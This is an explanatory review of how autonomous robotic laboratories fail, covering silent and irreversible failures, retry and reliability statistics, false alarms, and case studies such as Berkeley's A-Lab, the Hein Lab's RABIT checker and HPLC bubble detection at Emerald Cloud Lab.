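# Failures of autonomous robotic laboratories: irreversible experiments, scarce failure data and measures of reliability

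## What autonomous laboratories are and how they fail

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Researchers build them mostly for chemistry, materials science and biology, where a question such as which electrolyte conducts best can have far more possible answers than people could test by hand. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) traces the machinery, which is older than the name, to the 1980s, when laboratories scaled down industrial robot arms to move samples and dose reagents. Adam, a "robot scientist" from 2009, generated hypotheses about yeast genes as well as running the experiments to test them.

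People still work in these laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a robot transfers liquids while a technician loads plates, opens packages, replaces tips and resolves faults. Of the technician's tasks, only resolving faults counts as an intervention, meaning any action by a person to restart, repair or correct an automated run. Most autonomous laboratories also cannot switch to a new kind of experiment by themselves. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing ones can run only the procedures their engineers built them for, and that anything else takes extensive manual work. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) places a few platforms, including Adam, at level four on a five-level scale from assisted operation to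 full autonomy.

### One experiment from start to finish

*Towards a Modular Architecture for Science Factories* (Vescovi, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2023) describes a "color picker" at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that runs the whole cycle on a small scale, mixing colored liquids to match a target. An arm carries a fresh plate of small wells from a stacking machine to a liquid-handling robot, which mixes pigments in proportions the program chooses, at random for the first batch. The arm then takes the plate to a camera, and analysis software reads each well's color as three numbers, for red, green and blue. A sample's score is its distance from the target, so lower is better. For the gray target (120, 120, 120), a sample of color (r, g, b) scores √((r − 120)² + (g − 120)² + (b − 120)²). An evolutionary algorithm then picks the next batch by varying the best mixtures so far.

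Vescovi and colleagues gave each run 128 samples and varied only the batch size, the number of samples the robot mixed before each check of the results. Runs with smaller batches generally got closer to the target, though they took longer and luck in the first random guesses mattered a good deal. Checking more often gives the robot more chances to correct course, but it also makes more of its choices depend on earlier measurements, which is a problem if those measurements are wrong.

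A chemistry experiment with loose glassware follows the same steps. Suppose software is searching for the amount of a reagent that yields the most of some colored product, and it chooses 10 milliliters. A robot arm picks up a vial holding that amount, pours it into a beaker of a second solution, and stirs with a glass rod. A spectrometer measures how much light of each color the sample absorbs. The software converts this reading into a quantity of product and chooses the amount of reagent for the next beaker.

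*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, distinguishes two feedback loops. In the outer loop, measurements guide the next experiment, while in the inner loop, the outcome of each movement guides the next movement within a single experiment. For example, a robot that needs to place 200 grams on a balance should add 50 grams if the reading settles at 150, or 20 grams if it settles at 180. If a weight misses the pan, the reading doesn't change, so the robot must base its next step on the reading rather than assume that it placed the weight successfully.

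Many laboratories have the outer loop but little of the inner one. According to Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, planning algorithms usually decide what to do next and robots carry it out. Most installations have little perception or error handling, so the planner receives a reading from the spectrometer but cannot check whether the pouring and stirring were done correctly.

### Fixed lines, scripted arms, mobile robots and learned policies

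Laboratories differ greatly in how they move samples between steps. Vescovi and colleagues order the options from single-purpose devices, through fixed installations and programmable arms, to mobile robots and people who carry the samples. Flexibility increases along this range, while speed and reliability decrease. The choice of machinery also affects which failures are likely.

RoboChem, a platform for light-driven chemistry, is an example of fixed automation. Pumps and a liquid handler, rather than a robot arm, move chemicals through a reactor and on to an instrument that analyzes the product, which removes the risk of dropping a vial. But lines can block, deposits can build up on surfaces, and residue from one sample can carry over into the next. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review that also covers laboratories on Earth, describes a less visible problem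 in which a pump may execute its command while the volume it delivered remains unknown.

A scripted robot arm moves through stored positions. Wu and colleagues observe that such arms depend on precise fixtures and on every object being exactly where the program specifies. If someone has put the vial rack two centimeters too far to the left, the gripper closes on nothing, and the arm still goes through the motion of pouring into the beaker. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025), in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, call this open-loop operation: the workflow assumes flawless execution and has no step to check for errors. They consider this assumption unrealistic because manipulation errors are relatively common and people also load supplies in the wrong places.

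Mobile robots carry samples between separate stations, a design that *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) treats as central to the self-driving laboratory. They remove the need for a purpose-built track, but a wheeled base does not stop in exactly the same spot each time, which shifts the arm mounted on it. When Zhou and colleagues had an arm locate itself using a printed marker 20 millimeters wide, it ended up 2.42 millimeters from its target on average. Filtering the camera image cut this error to 1.51 millimeters, and a 75-millimeter marker reduced it to 1.02. An error of a millimeter can matter in some tasks, such as lowering a vial into a snug hole.

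Learned control is the newest approach and uses two kinds of AI model. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can inspect equipment but does not move anything itself. Zhou and colleagues show one a photograph of a rack and ask whether the rack sits properly on its holder. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pour the vial into the beaker", into robot movements. Developers train these policies on trajectories, each of which is the recorded sequence of a robot's positions, actions and camera images during one attempt at a task. *LabVLA* (2026) evaluates such a policy in simulation on six laboratory operations, including picking up labware, pouring liquids and heating beakers.

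A learned policy may cope with a rack that has moved, where a fixed script would not. But it can also carry out the wrong action skillfully. In the weighing trials of *Labference*, some policies picked up the wrong standard weight and transferred it to the balance without mishap. The equivalent in the pouring example would be to pour from the neighboring vial without spilling, an error that could not be detected with a camera that checked only for spills.

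### Negative results, invalid measurements and operational failures

Suppose the beaker stays pale and the spectrometer measures almost no product. The laboratory can't identify the cause from that reading alone. In their space review, Wang and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations, and everything the laboratory does next depends on which one is correct.

The chemistry may not work at 10 milliliters. That is a negative result: a correctly executed and measured experiment that did not give the hoped-for outcome. It is good data if checks on the execution and measurement support it. Or the product may be present but the reading wrong, perhaps because of a dirty window on the spectrometer. This is an invalid measurement, and it undermines any claim based on the reading. Or half the vial's contents may have spilled onto the bench. A spill is an operational failure, a failure to carry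 out the planned procedure. Other examples are failed transfers, blocked lines and unavailable instruments.

The laboratory should record the negative result as it stands, clean the dirty window and measure the same beaker again, and repeat the experiment after the spill. An optimizer that treats all three as low scores learns a false relation between the amount of reagent and the yield. Wang and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of attributing every disappointing result to faulty hardware, which throws away informative observations.

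Validity also depends on the question being asked. If a balance under the beaker had recorded that only 5 milliliters arrived, the experiment's reading would still be useless as evidence about the effect of adding 10 milliliters, but it could be decent evidence about the effect of adding 5.

In practice the categories can be hard to tell apart, even for people. The space review describes an experiment on human muscle tissue aboard the International Space Station in which the flow readings became uncertain. Either the tissue was losing its supply of fluid or the sensor was wrong, possibly because of bubbles or salt. The team stopped the experiment after 10 of the planned 14 days, preserved the samples and recovered usable material from them. BioSentinel, a small satellite, carried yeast into deep space to study radiation. Its payload operated, but the yeast did not grow, and long storage before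 launch probably contributed. Biologists can therefore learn little about radiation from the lack of growth, although a log of completed commands might look like one from a sound experiment with a negative result.

### Which failures the software notices

Vescovi and colleagues instead classify errors by how they appear during a run. A *software error* is one that an instrument or its control program detects and reports, so that other software can respond. In the pouring example, the gripper's controller might report that it is offline before the arm reaches the vial, and the workflow program can then reset it or call for help. An *operational error* prevents the procedure from going as planned but is not reported. For example, a misaligned arm might drop the vial, report a completed transfer, and continue through the pouring and stirring steps without it. An *experiment error* occurs when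 the robot picks up, pours and stirs correctly but the result is unexpected, such as when no color appears. "Error" is an odd word for this, since the procedure may need changing or the laboratory may have learned something new.

The two schemes do not match exactly. The offline gripper and the dropped vial are both operational failures in the wider sense, because neither planned procedure happened. They differ only in whether anyone is alerted. The dirty spectrometer window fits less well because it stops nothing and triggers no alarm, so it looks like an experiment error.

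*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit failures, which a device reports, from implicit ones, in which the device keeps working but violates an assumption that the results depend on. For example, an incubator whose calibration has lapsed may keep displaying the set temperature while the chamber drifts away from it, so the workflow finishes without an error but produces biased data. Explicit failures can also be hard to handle. A communication timeout shows that something went wrong, but not whether the command ran in full, in part or not at all. If the connection fails while a vial is tipping, a script that fetches another vial and starts again may double the dose.

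A silent failure is an operational failure that the equipment does not report, so bad data pass as good. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a checking system for liquid-handling robots, stresses that the damage compounds because each corrupted result affects later model updates and suggested experiments. In the earlier example of the dropped vial, the software records that 10 milliliters yields nothing and tries other amounts. If 10 milliliters was the best amount, the search may never return to it. A chemist at the bench would have seen the broken glass. Yang and colleagues note that scientists who work with a remote laboratory see mainly logs, dashboards and limited instrument data, and that undetected faults can accumulate over many runs.

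A failure that stops the run is at least visible. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night in Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes and tests new materials, the run halts and a graduate student gets an alert, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Vescovi and colleagues try to make failures detectable that would otherwise go unnoticed, for instance by adding checks for reagents that have run out, and they suggest monitoring with cameras or other sensors that are independent of the instrument. They also propose measuring how automated a laboratory is by the time it runs without human intervention. A supervisor model follows a robot's attempt and also proposes corrections when something goes wrong.

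Some failures cannot be corrected. Dropping an empty vial on a soft mat wastes a few seconds, but dropping a full one may destroy the only sample of a compound. Nor can a robot arm take back a reagent it has just added to a beaker. A failure is irreversible if nobody can restore the sample, equipment or room to its earlier state at acceptable cost. Its severity is how much harm it does or threatens, graded on a stated scale.

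### Three difficulties

In *LabRobFail*, a large set of simulated robot failures, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) name three obstacles to reliable laboratory robots. Many laboratory steps are irreversible, which leaves little room for trial and error. Records of failure are also scarce. Robots train largely on successful trajectories, and collecting real failures is costly and dangerous. Some researchers therefore use failure injection, deliberately causing faults in simulation or on real equipment to study them. Finally, the usual measures are coarse. A success rate, the share of attempts that end in the required final state, counts a dropped vial and a wrong vial both as zero. It doesn't indicate how severe a failure was or when it began. Identifying that moment in a recording is called temporal localization.

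## Why irreversible steps and rare failures make reliability hard to prove

A failed step is usually retried, but whether that works depends on what the failure did. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify laboratory operations by what happens when a robot repeats them. Some operations change nothing, such as looking at a rack again. Others can be compensated for, either by undoing the step or by discarding the sample and making a new one. The rest consume the sample. Xu and colleagues want laboratories to declare each operation's category in advance, because it depends mainly on the operation rather than on how good the robot is.

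Repeating a step may do harm even when it looks safe. Photographing a sample again is safe unless the light bleaches its dye or harms living cells. Repeating an interrupted pour may double the dose. Making a fresh sample avoids that problem, but the new sample has its own history, and the laboratory has to record it as a different object.

### Samples, equipment and people

Losing a sample matters little when the ingredients are cheap. The color-mixing robot at Argonne can fill another well, but no robot can replace the last few milligrams of a compound that took months to make. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with gels, polymers and similar materials. Their properties depend on processing, including the order of mixing and the curing temperatures, so two samples with the same recipe can differ. A mistake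 in an early step may have no visible effect until a later test, by which time the material has set.

Damaged equipment can usually be repaired or replaced, given enough money and time. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for autonomous laboratories, lists robot collisions among reported laboratory incidents and attributes them to incomplete models of the workspace or blocked sensors. A collision that breaks a robot's arm stops the run, but if it only knocks the arm slightly out of line, the robot may keep working and spoil samples for days.

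Spills and fires can injure people and damage the laboratory. The policy review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* lists toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry and materials science, but notes that most of these laboratories use small quantities, which limits the scale of an accident. Small quantities offer less protection in biology because an escaped pathogen can multiply.

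Robots also add hazards. Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT*, point out that the laser scanners on mobile robots miss objects as small as a vial or a contaminated glove, so a robot may drive through whatever an earlier failure left on the floor. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, warn that a mobile robot's lithium battery could make a nearby fire more severe. Their preprint, *Chemist Eye* (2025), notes that fire detection systems in these laboratories cannot control the robots, which might keep working until someone shuts them down by hand.

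One event can fall under all three headings. A dropped vial of solvent may ruin the sample, jam a gripper with glass and leave a flammable puddle.

### Are failures at home easier to undo?

Researchers are only partly right when they contrast laboratories with homes by whether failures can be reversed, as they often do. In *LabRobFail*, for example, Wang and colleagues describe household failures as "often reversible" and laboratory processes as irreversible.

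In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that gives each object a health score, which starts at 100 and falls as the object suffers excessive force, extreme temperatures or contact with liquids. Nothing in their formula lets the score rise again. They made 32 household tasks that a robot can complete either safely or by a destructive shortcut, and they observe that ordinary benchmarks count both as successes. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) contains 91 hazardous household scenes based on safety standards and home-insurance surveys.

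Many laboratory failures are easy to undo. A gripper that closes on nothing can open and close again. Wu and colleagues class a dropped vial as a severe fault, but in their trials remote operators steered a robot arm down at an angle, picked up the fallen vial and put it in its holder. If the vial is capped and intact, the experiment may be unaffected.

Household and laboratory tasks differ in how much error they tolerate. A cup that a robot sets down two centimeters out of place is still clean, but a vial left open ten minutes too long can look unchanged and be useless. It therefore makes more sense to classify failures by the operation and the cost of replacing the materials it used than by the kind of building the robot works in.

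### Valid code, unsafe command

An irreversible operation has to be checked before it runs, and checking that the command is valid code is not enough. *Safe-SDL* calls the difference between a command that the software accepts and one that is safe to carry out the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". In its main example, an AI planner orders a reactor to inject all of a catalyst at once. The command is valid, but a simulation predicts that the temperature would rise rapidly to 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling could handle. The safety software rejects the command, and the planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which releases heat slowly enough for the cooling to handle.

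Ordinary language widens the gap. Xu and colleagues give the example "add the reagent and heat gently", which doesn't specify the reagent, the amount, the order or the temperature. Someone who knows the chemistry has to decide these. A language model may invent a parameter missing from the protocol, and the resulting command can still pass every format check.

*Safe-SDL* proposes several safeguards, starting with an explicit list of operating limits, such as maximum pressures, incompatible chemicals and areas the robot arm must not enter. Before each operation, the software reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation and tests the result against these limits. It sends the command only after these steps, then checks with sensors that the intended change took place.

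During the operation, a controller called a control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach danger. If a reactor must stay below 80 °C, the remaining margin, *h*, is 80 minus the current temperature. The controller lets *h* shrink no faster than γ*h*, where γ is a constant the engineers choose. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, but only 0.1 °C a minute at 79 °C. The controller passes on any planner command that respects this limit and replaces any other with the closest command that does.

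The guarantee holds only if the thermometer is accurate and the controller has enough cooling power to enforce the limit, which it may not have if all of the catalyst is already in the reactor. *Safe-SDL* models the procedure before each operation on database transactions, which a computer can roll back when something goes wrong. This protection is also limited, because a laboratory can cancel an operation that it has only simulated but cannot undo a physical step such as pouring a liquid.

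Wrong measurements can also get past these checks. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system treated the synthesis as successful, continued to the next reactions and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which could tell the compounds apart.

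For these reasons, engineers keep some protections outside the software. *Safe-SDL* recommends relief valves that open under pressure even if every computer has failed, and processes that never hold enough energy to do serious harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also argues that even the most capable planner should be physically unable to override a safety interlock. Some processes leave no alternative, such as flash heating, which can pass 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, before a person could react.

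The support for the framework is mostly argument. *Safe-SDL* lists types of incident, including overheating under AI-recommended conditions and mix-ups between incompatible materials, but it does not count the incidents or measure how often the safeguards would have stopped them.

### How retries change the odds

A small calculation shows how much depends on being able to try again. Its numbers are an illustration and describe no particular laboratory.

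Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and that after a failed attempt the robot can retry with probability *r*. Let *s* be the probability that the step eventually succeeds. Either the first attempt works, with probability *p*, or it fails in a way that permits a retry, with probability (1 − *p*)*r*, and the robot is back where it started. So *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*rs*, which gives

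*s* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*r*).

A run of 20 such steps succeeds with probability *s*²⁰. For *p* = 0.9:

| Chance that a failed step can be retried (*r*) | Eventual success of one step | Success of a 20-step run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about one in eight 20-step runs if it cannot retry, and all of them if it can repeat every failed step until it succeeds. Without retries, it would need to succeed at 99.5% of its steps to complete 90% of its runs. Real workflows mix reversible and irreversible steps. If only five of the 20 steps are irreversible and the robot can repeat the others freely, the run succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. It can therefore be worth redesigning a few irreversible steps before improving the robot in general.

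The value of *r* also depends on perception, because a robot retries only the failures it detects. If it detects 80% of failures and can recover from 60% of those, *r* is 0.48. An undetected failure therefore lowers the chance of success as much as an irreversible one.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a second try has the same chance of success as the first. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains when this is wrong. It separates slips, such as a fumbled grasp, from traps, in which the robot's approach is unsuited to the task. A robot that turns a key clockwise in a lock that opens counterclockwise will fail every time until it changes its approach. Suppose that half of the failures in the illustration are traps and the robot never changes its approach. Then each step succeeds at most 95% of the time, and even unlimited retries raise the 20-step run's chance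 of success to only about 0.36.

Xie and colleagues built 40 simulated tasks around such traps and had AI models control a robot arm. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and 86.7% within three. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, so the rise alone does not prove that the model learned from its mistakes. To test this, the researchers also had fresh agents retry with no memory of the first failure, and they did worse than the agents that remembered it. But on 34 of the 40 tasks, the simulator put every object back in place between attempts. In a real room a person would have to do that, and in a laboratory nobody could restore a spent sample.

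Steps can also depend on one another, which can make a run more likely to succeed. Suppose a gripper is misaligned one day in ten, when it fails at every step, and works perfectly on the other nine. Its average success rate per step is still 90%, but 90% of its 20-step runs succeed, compared with 12% if each step failed independently. The average alone is therefore not enough to predict how often runs will succeed.

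### How many clean runs are enough?

These calculations took *p* as known, but a laboratory has to estimate it. This is hard when failures are rare, because most runs contain none.

If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free runs, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 trials without a failure allow a rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 trials up to 5.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failure-free runs, or five months at two runs a day.

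Each failure during testing increases the number of runs needed to demonstrate reliability. Showing a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 runs with no failures, about 470 with one and about 630 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify the reliability of learned policies, uses a looser standard, a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. About 45 trials are enough if none fails, but the number needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. If engineers change the robot in response to a failure, it is strictly speaking a new robot, and they should start counting again.

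*Safe-SDL* recommends that a laboratory gain more autonomy only after a record of operation without incidents, typically "hundreds of successful operations". That is reasonable when the risk is a spoiled sample, but much too little when it is a fire, since 300 clean runs are compatible with a fire in one run out of every 100. Showing that fires happen in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. This is another reason to use relief valves and interlocks whose effect does not depend on the robot's record.

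Ordinary success rates are uncertain as well. If a robot succeeds in 19 of 25 attempts, or 76%, the exact 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result) runs from about 55% to 91%. Doubling the test to 38 successes in 50 attempts narrows the interval only to about 62% to 87%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten points either way takes about 100 real attempts. Comparing two robots takes even more. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each.

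All of these figures assume independent trials under constant conditions. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) report a counterexample in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. Their robots folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts from a fixed set of starting positions. After someone reorganized the laboratory, the same policy failed in all eight attempts from those positions. If the true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. The starting position also mattered, because the policy always succeeded from some positions and mostly failed from another. Five attempts from one position therefore provide less information about overall reliability than five independent trials would.

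Chen and colleagues list slower changes of the same kind, such as drifting instruments, aging reagents and differences between batches of a chemical. If a laboratory takes five months to collect 300 clean runs, its equipment may have changed so much by the end that the first hundred are no longer evidence of its current reliability.

### False alarms

If a laboratory cannot prove that failures are rare enough, it can try to detect them as they happen. But when failures are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 1% of runs fail and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of both good and bad runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 fail and the detector catches 9 of them. It also raises an alarm on 99 of the 990 good runs, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are real.

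Catching more failures barely increases the share of alarms that are real. If a detector catches 99% of failures but still raises false alarms in 10% of good runs, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of good runs, by contrast, makes nearly half of the alarms real. If the detector checks each of 20 steps separately, with a 10% chance of a false alarm at each, only about 12% of good runs will finish uninterrupted.

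Veeramani and colleagues observe that false alarms halt workflows and call in researchers unnecessarily, which defeats the purpose of automation. A pause can also spoil a sample if the reaction is time-sensitive, so a false alarm may cause an irreversible failure. People who answer eleven false alarms for every real one are likely to start ignoring alarms.

Tests of detectors can easily hide this problem because they contain far more failures than normal operation does. Veeramani and colleagues tested their hazard detection system for a mobile robot in 60 runs, placing hazards in half of them. The system made no mistakes, but 30 hazard-free runs without a false alarm are still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, in a laboratory where 1% of runs contain a hazard, only about one alarm in ten would be real, even if the system never missed a hazard.

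### Two robots with the same success rate

Two hypothetical robots each complete 90 of 100 runs without help. The first fails ten times by closing its gripper beside an empty vial. Each time, it detects the error within seconds and stops, and a technician moves the vial and restarts the robot. Together, the ten failures delay the work by perhaps half an hour.

The second robot fails ten times by picking up the wrong reagent and pouring it into the sample. Nobody notices until the final measurement six hours later, and the failures go unnoticed if that measurement looks plausible. They waste ten samples and 60 hours of work, and some of the mixtures might have been dangerous. Both robots have a success rate of 90%. A severity scale would distinguish them, and some benchmarks now include one.

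The time of detection matters just as much, because a warning can save the sample only if it comes before the step that can't be undone. If the second robot read the label after picking up the bottle but before tipping it, it could put the bottle back and take the right one, losing only a few seconds. A warning one second after the pour would be nearly as useless for saving the sample as one six hours later, although the earlier warning would spare the laboratory the remaining work.

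That can be hard to achieve with learned policies, many of which issue movements in short batches. Xu and colleagues warn that if an object starts to slip partway through a batch, the robot carries out the remaining movements before the model can react. While the robot is touching something, they recommend using shorter batches or a separate fast controller that responds directly to force.

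## Failures recorded in working laboratories

Some evidence of what goes wrong in laboratories comes from ones that were trying to do chemistry rather than study failure. It consists of alarms, command logs, instrument readings and researchers' accounts. Few people collected it to estimate how often failures happen.

### Jams and misread results at the A-Lab

Berkeley's A-Lab bakes powdered ingredients in ovens and examines the products with X-ray diffraction, which helps identify crystals by how they scatter X-rays. When a jam, a spill or a missing ingredient stops its robots at night, the graduate student who gets the alert can check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely, according to Scientific American.

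Restarting the robots does not necessarily save the experiment, since a powder left open for hours may have absorbed moisture. In their review of space laboratories, Wang and colleagues therefore want claims of recovery to be based on checks of the sample and the measurement, not only on a cleared alarm. Scientific American identifies some of the A-Lab's faults but gives no count of alerts or rescued samples, so its account does not show how often the faults occurred.

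An alarm for jammed racks could not have caught the A-Lab's best-known error. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in a matter of days. *Nature* later published a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The corrected count is 36 of 57, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%.

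Both objections concern how the results were interpreted rather than how the samples were handled. A robot can weigh, heat and scan a powder correctly, and software or a person can still misread the diffraction pattern, for example because a known compound and a supposedly new one scatter X-rays in similar ways. The mistake then spreads as a silent failure would, because the A-Lab uses each result to choose the next experiment.

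Neither count measures the robots' reliability. Some of the 21 targets missing from the corrected total may have failed because samples spilled, but others may be compounds that nobody could make from those ingredients at those temperatures, which would be negative results.

### Command logs at the Hein Lab

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia uses robot arms for synthetic organic chemistry. *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* (Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues, 2022) presented three months of commands from the lab's machines. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that looks for hostile or abnormal activity. The researchers were worried mainly about attackers who might take over a robot arm, but their data are just as relevant to ordinary mistakes.

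Researchers placed a tracing program between the experiment scripts and the equipment. For each command, the program recorded the time, the function, its settings, the device's reply and any error. This delayed each command by only about two milliseconds. The log contains 128,785 commands of 52 types. The researchers also recorded the state of one robotic arm every 40 milliseconds, including the electric current in its joints, which produced more than 40 million entries.

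The log is large but contains few known failures. The researchers supervised 25 experiments, three of which had anomalies. They trained a model on which commands usually follow one another and used it to flag experiments with unlikely sequences. Using sequences of three commands, the model flagged all three anomalous experiments and four of the 22 normal ones, so only three of its seven alarms were correct. Sequences of two commands produced nine false alarms, and sequences of four produced five. Because there were only three anomalies, detecting all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detector that misses as many as 63% of anomalies.

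Commands also leave out much of what happens on the bench. If the gripper misses a vial, the script still sends the same commands and the log looks normal. Measurements of electric current can supply some of the missing information. Gujarati and colleagues found that the arm drew more current when it carried 1,000 grams than when it carried 20. But a small glass vial weighs far less than the 980-gram difference, so this test does not show that current alone would reveal a missing vial.

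### Sixteen planted bugs

The same group used the log to build a safety checker, described in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024). The checker was meant to prevent incidents like those the laboratory had already had. The glass door of a dosing device had broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command that opens it before the arm moves in. One of the laboratory's researchers also described driving an arm into nearby equipment.

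RABIT works from a list of rules. Eleven apply to most laboratories, including one that an arm can't enter a device whose door is closed. Four are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that solid must go into a container before liquid. Wattoo and colleagues inferred some rules from the command log and took others from existing scripts and the laboratory's researchers. Where the log conflicted with what the researchers said, they followed the researchers. This was sensible, since a log shows what people usually do, which may not be safe.

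While an experiment runs, RABIT tracks the state of the devices, such as which doors are open and what each arm is holding. It checks every command against the rules before passing it on. If a command breaks a rule, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. Otherwise it lets the command run, then reads the devices' new state and compares it with the expected state.

To test it, Wattoo and colleagues asked a collaborator to play a careless programmer and introduce dangerous mistakes into working scripts. The scripts ran on inexpensive robot arms surrounded by toys and cardboard models of the real equipment. Of 16 mistakes, RABIT caught eight. The researchers then fixed some of its weaknesses, which raised the total to 12, and a simulation of the arm's path added one more. RABIT never raised a false alarm. They also graded the mistakes by the damage each could do, and reported how many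 RABIT caught after the fixes but without the simulation:

| Possible damage | Mistakes planted | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Damage to the arm's platform, the walls or the vial racks | 6 | 4 |
| Broken expensive equipment | 6 | 6 |

RABIT at first failed to prevent collisions between two arms because each arm used its own coordinates, and converting between them produced an average error of three centimeters. The researchers avoided the problem by letting only one arm move at a time or by giving each arm its own space. RABIT also failed to stop an arm from smashing a vial into the platform because it accounted for the arm's length but not the vial's. When the script left out the command to pick up a vial, the experiment continued without one. RABIT still could not detect this error because the gripper had no pressure sensor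 and no camera monitored it.

Eight out of 16 is the fairest estimate of how RABIT would do on new mistakes of this kind, because the later totals come from the same mistakes that guided the repairs. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rate as the chance of catching unsafe behavior in normal use. All 16 mistakes were errors in code, so the estimate doesn't cover hardware faults such as a worn gripper or a blocked syringe, which can spoil an experiment even when its script is correct.

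A checker like this also has drawbacks. Stopping the arm immediately can be dangerous if it is holding a volatile liquid, because someone might bump into it. A researcher at the Hein Lab needed about three hours to describe the equipment for RABIT, and the developers spent another four hours correcting the entries, including a minus sign that should have been a plus. Staff at the nearby Berlinguette Lab told Wattoo and colleagues that they had stopped using safety sensors because the sensors malfunctioned and might raise frequent false alarms.

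### Air bubbles in chromatography

The largest record with labels for a specific fault comes from Emerald Cloud Lab, a company whose customers run experiments remotely. Gusev, Kline and colleagues, a team that includes Emerald employees, studied high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* (2025). In HPLC, a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a packed column. Different compounds take different times to come out, and a detector records each as a peak. An air bubble in the line can shift, distort or erase a peak, but the instrument keeps running and returns a result.

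Bubbles also disturb the pump's pressure, so the researchers looked for them in the pressure data. They had 25,423 past runs, too many to inspect by hand, and guessed that about 1% contained bubbles. An expert first found 93 affected runs. The researchers trained a program on these and on ten times as many presumably clean runs, then used it to search the archive. The expert inspected the runs that the program rated most likely to contain bubbles and those it classified with the least certainty, and the researchers retrained the program with the new labels. After three rounds of labeling, they had 700 affected runs. The final version was a neural network that takes the pressure curve directly as input.

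They tested it on 967 new runs, all of which an expert had labeled. Its accuracy was 0.96 and its F1 score, which takes into account both missed bubbles and false alarms, was 0.92. These two numbers also reveal roughly how common the bubbles were. An accuracy of 0.96 means about 39 mistakes. If *T* is the number of bubble runs that the program caught, then

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + mistakes),

and an F1 score of 0.92 gives a *T* of about 224. Adding the bubbles it missed, around a quarter of the runs were affected. Allowing for rounding in the published scores, the share could be anywhere from a fifth to a third. The paper says only that bubbles were more frequent than expected, but this is a long way from 1%. It also puts the accuracy in perspective, because a program that called every run clean would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

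Gusev and colleagues say that more than 90% of the time the bubbles pass without making an appreciable difference, as measured by the laboratory's routine instrument tests, so spoiled results may be much rarer than bubbles. Some purification runs, however, use up the whole sample. The program examines the pressure curve only after the run has finished, so it can warn the customer not to trust the result but can't recover the sample.

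The researchers also used the record to compare eight instruments, each with at least 100 runs, and found that one had unusually many likely bubbles. Its check valves, which keep liquid from flowing backward, were faulty. After engineers replaced them, signs of bubbles became less common. Emerald tests its instruments weekly or monthly with known samples, but these tests can easily miss a fault that comes and goes. Comparing many runs revealed a problem that a technician who saw one bubble would probably have blamed on bad luck.

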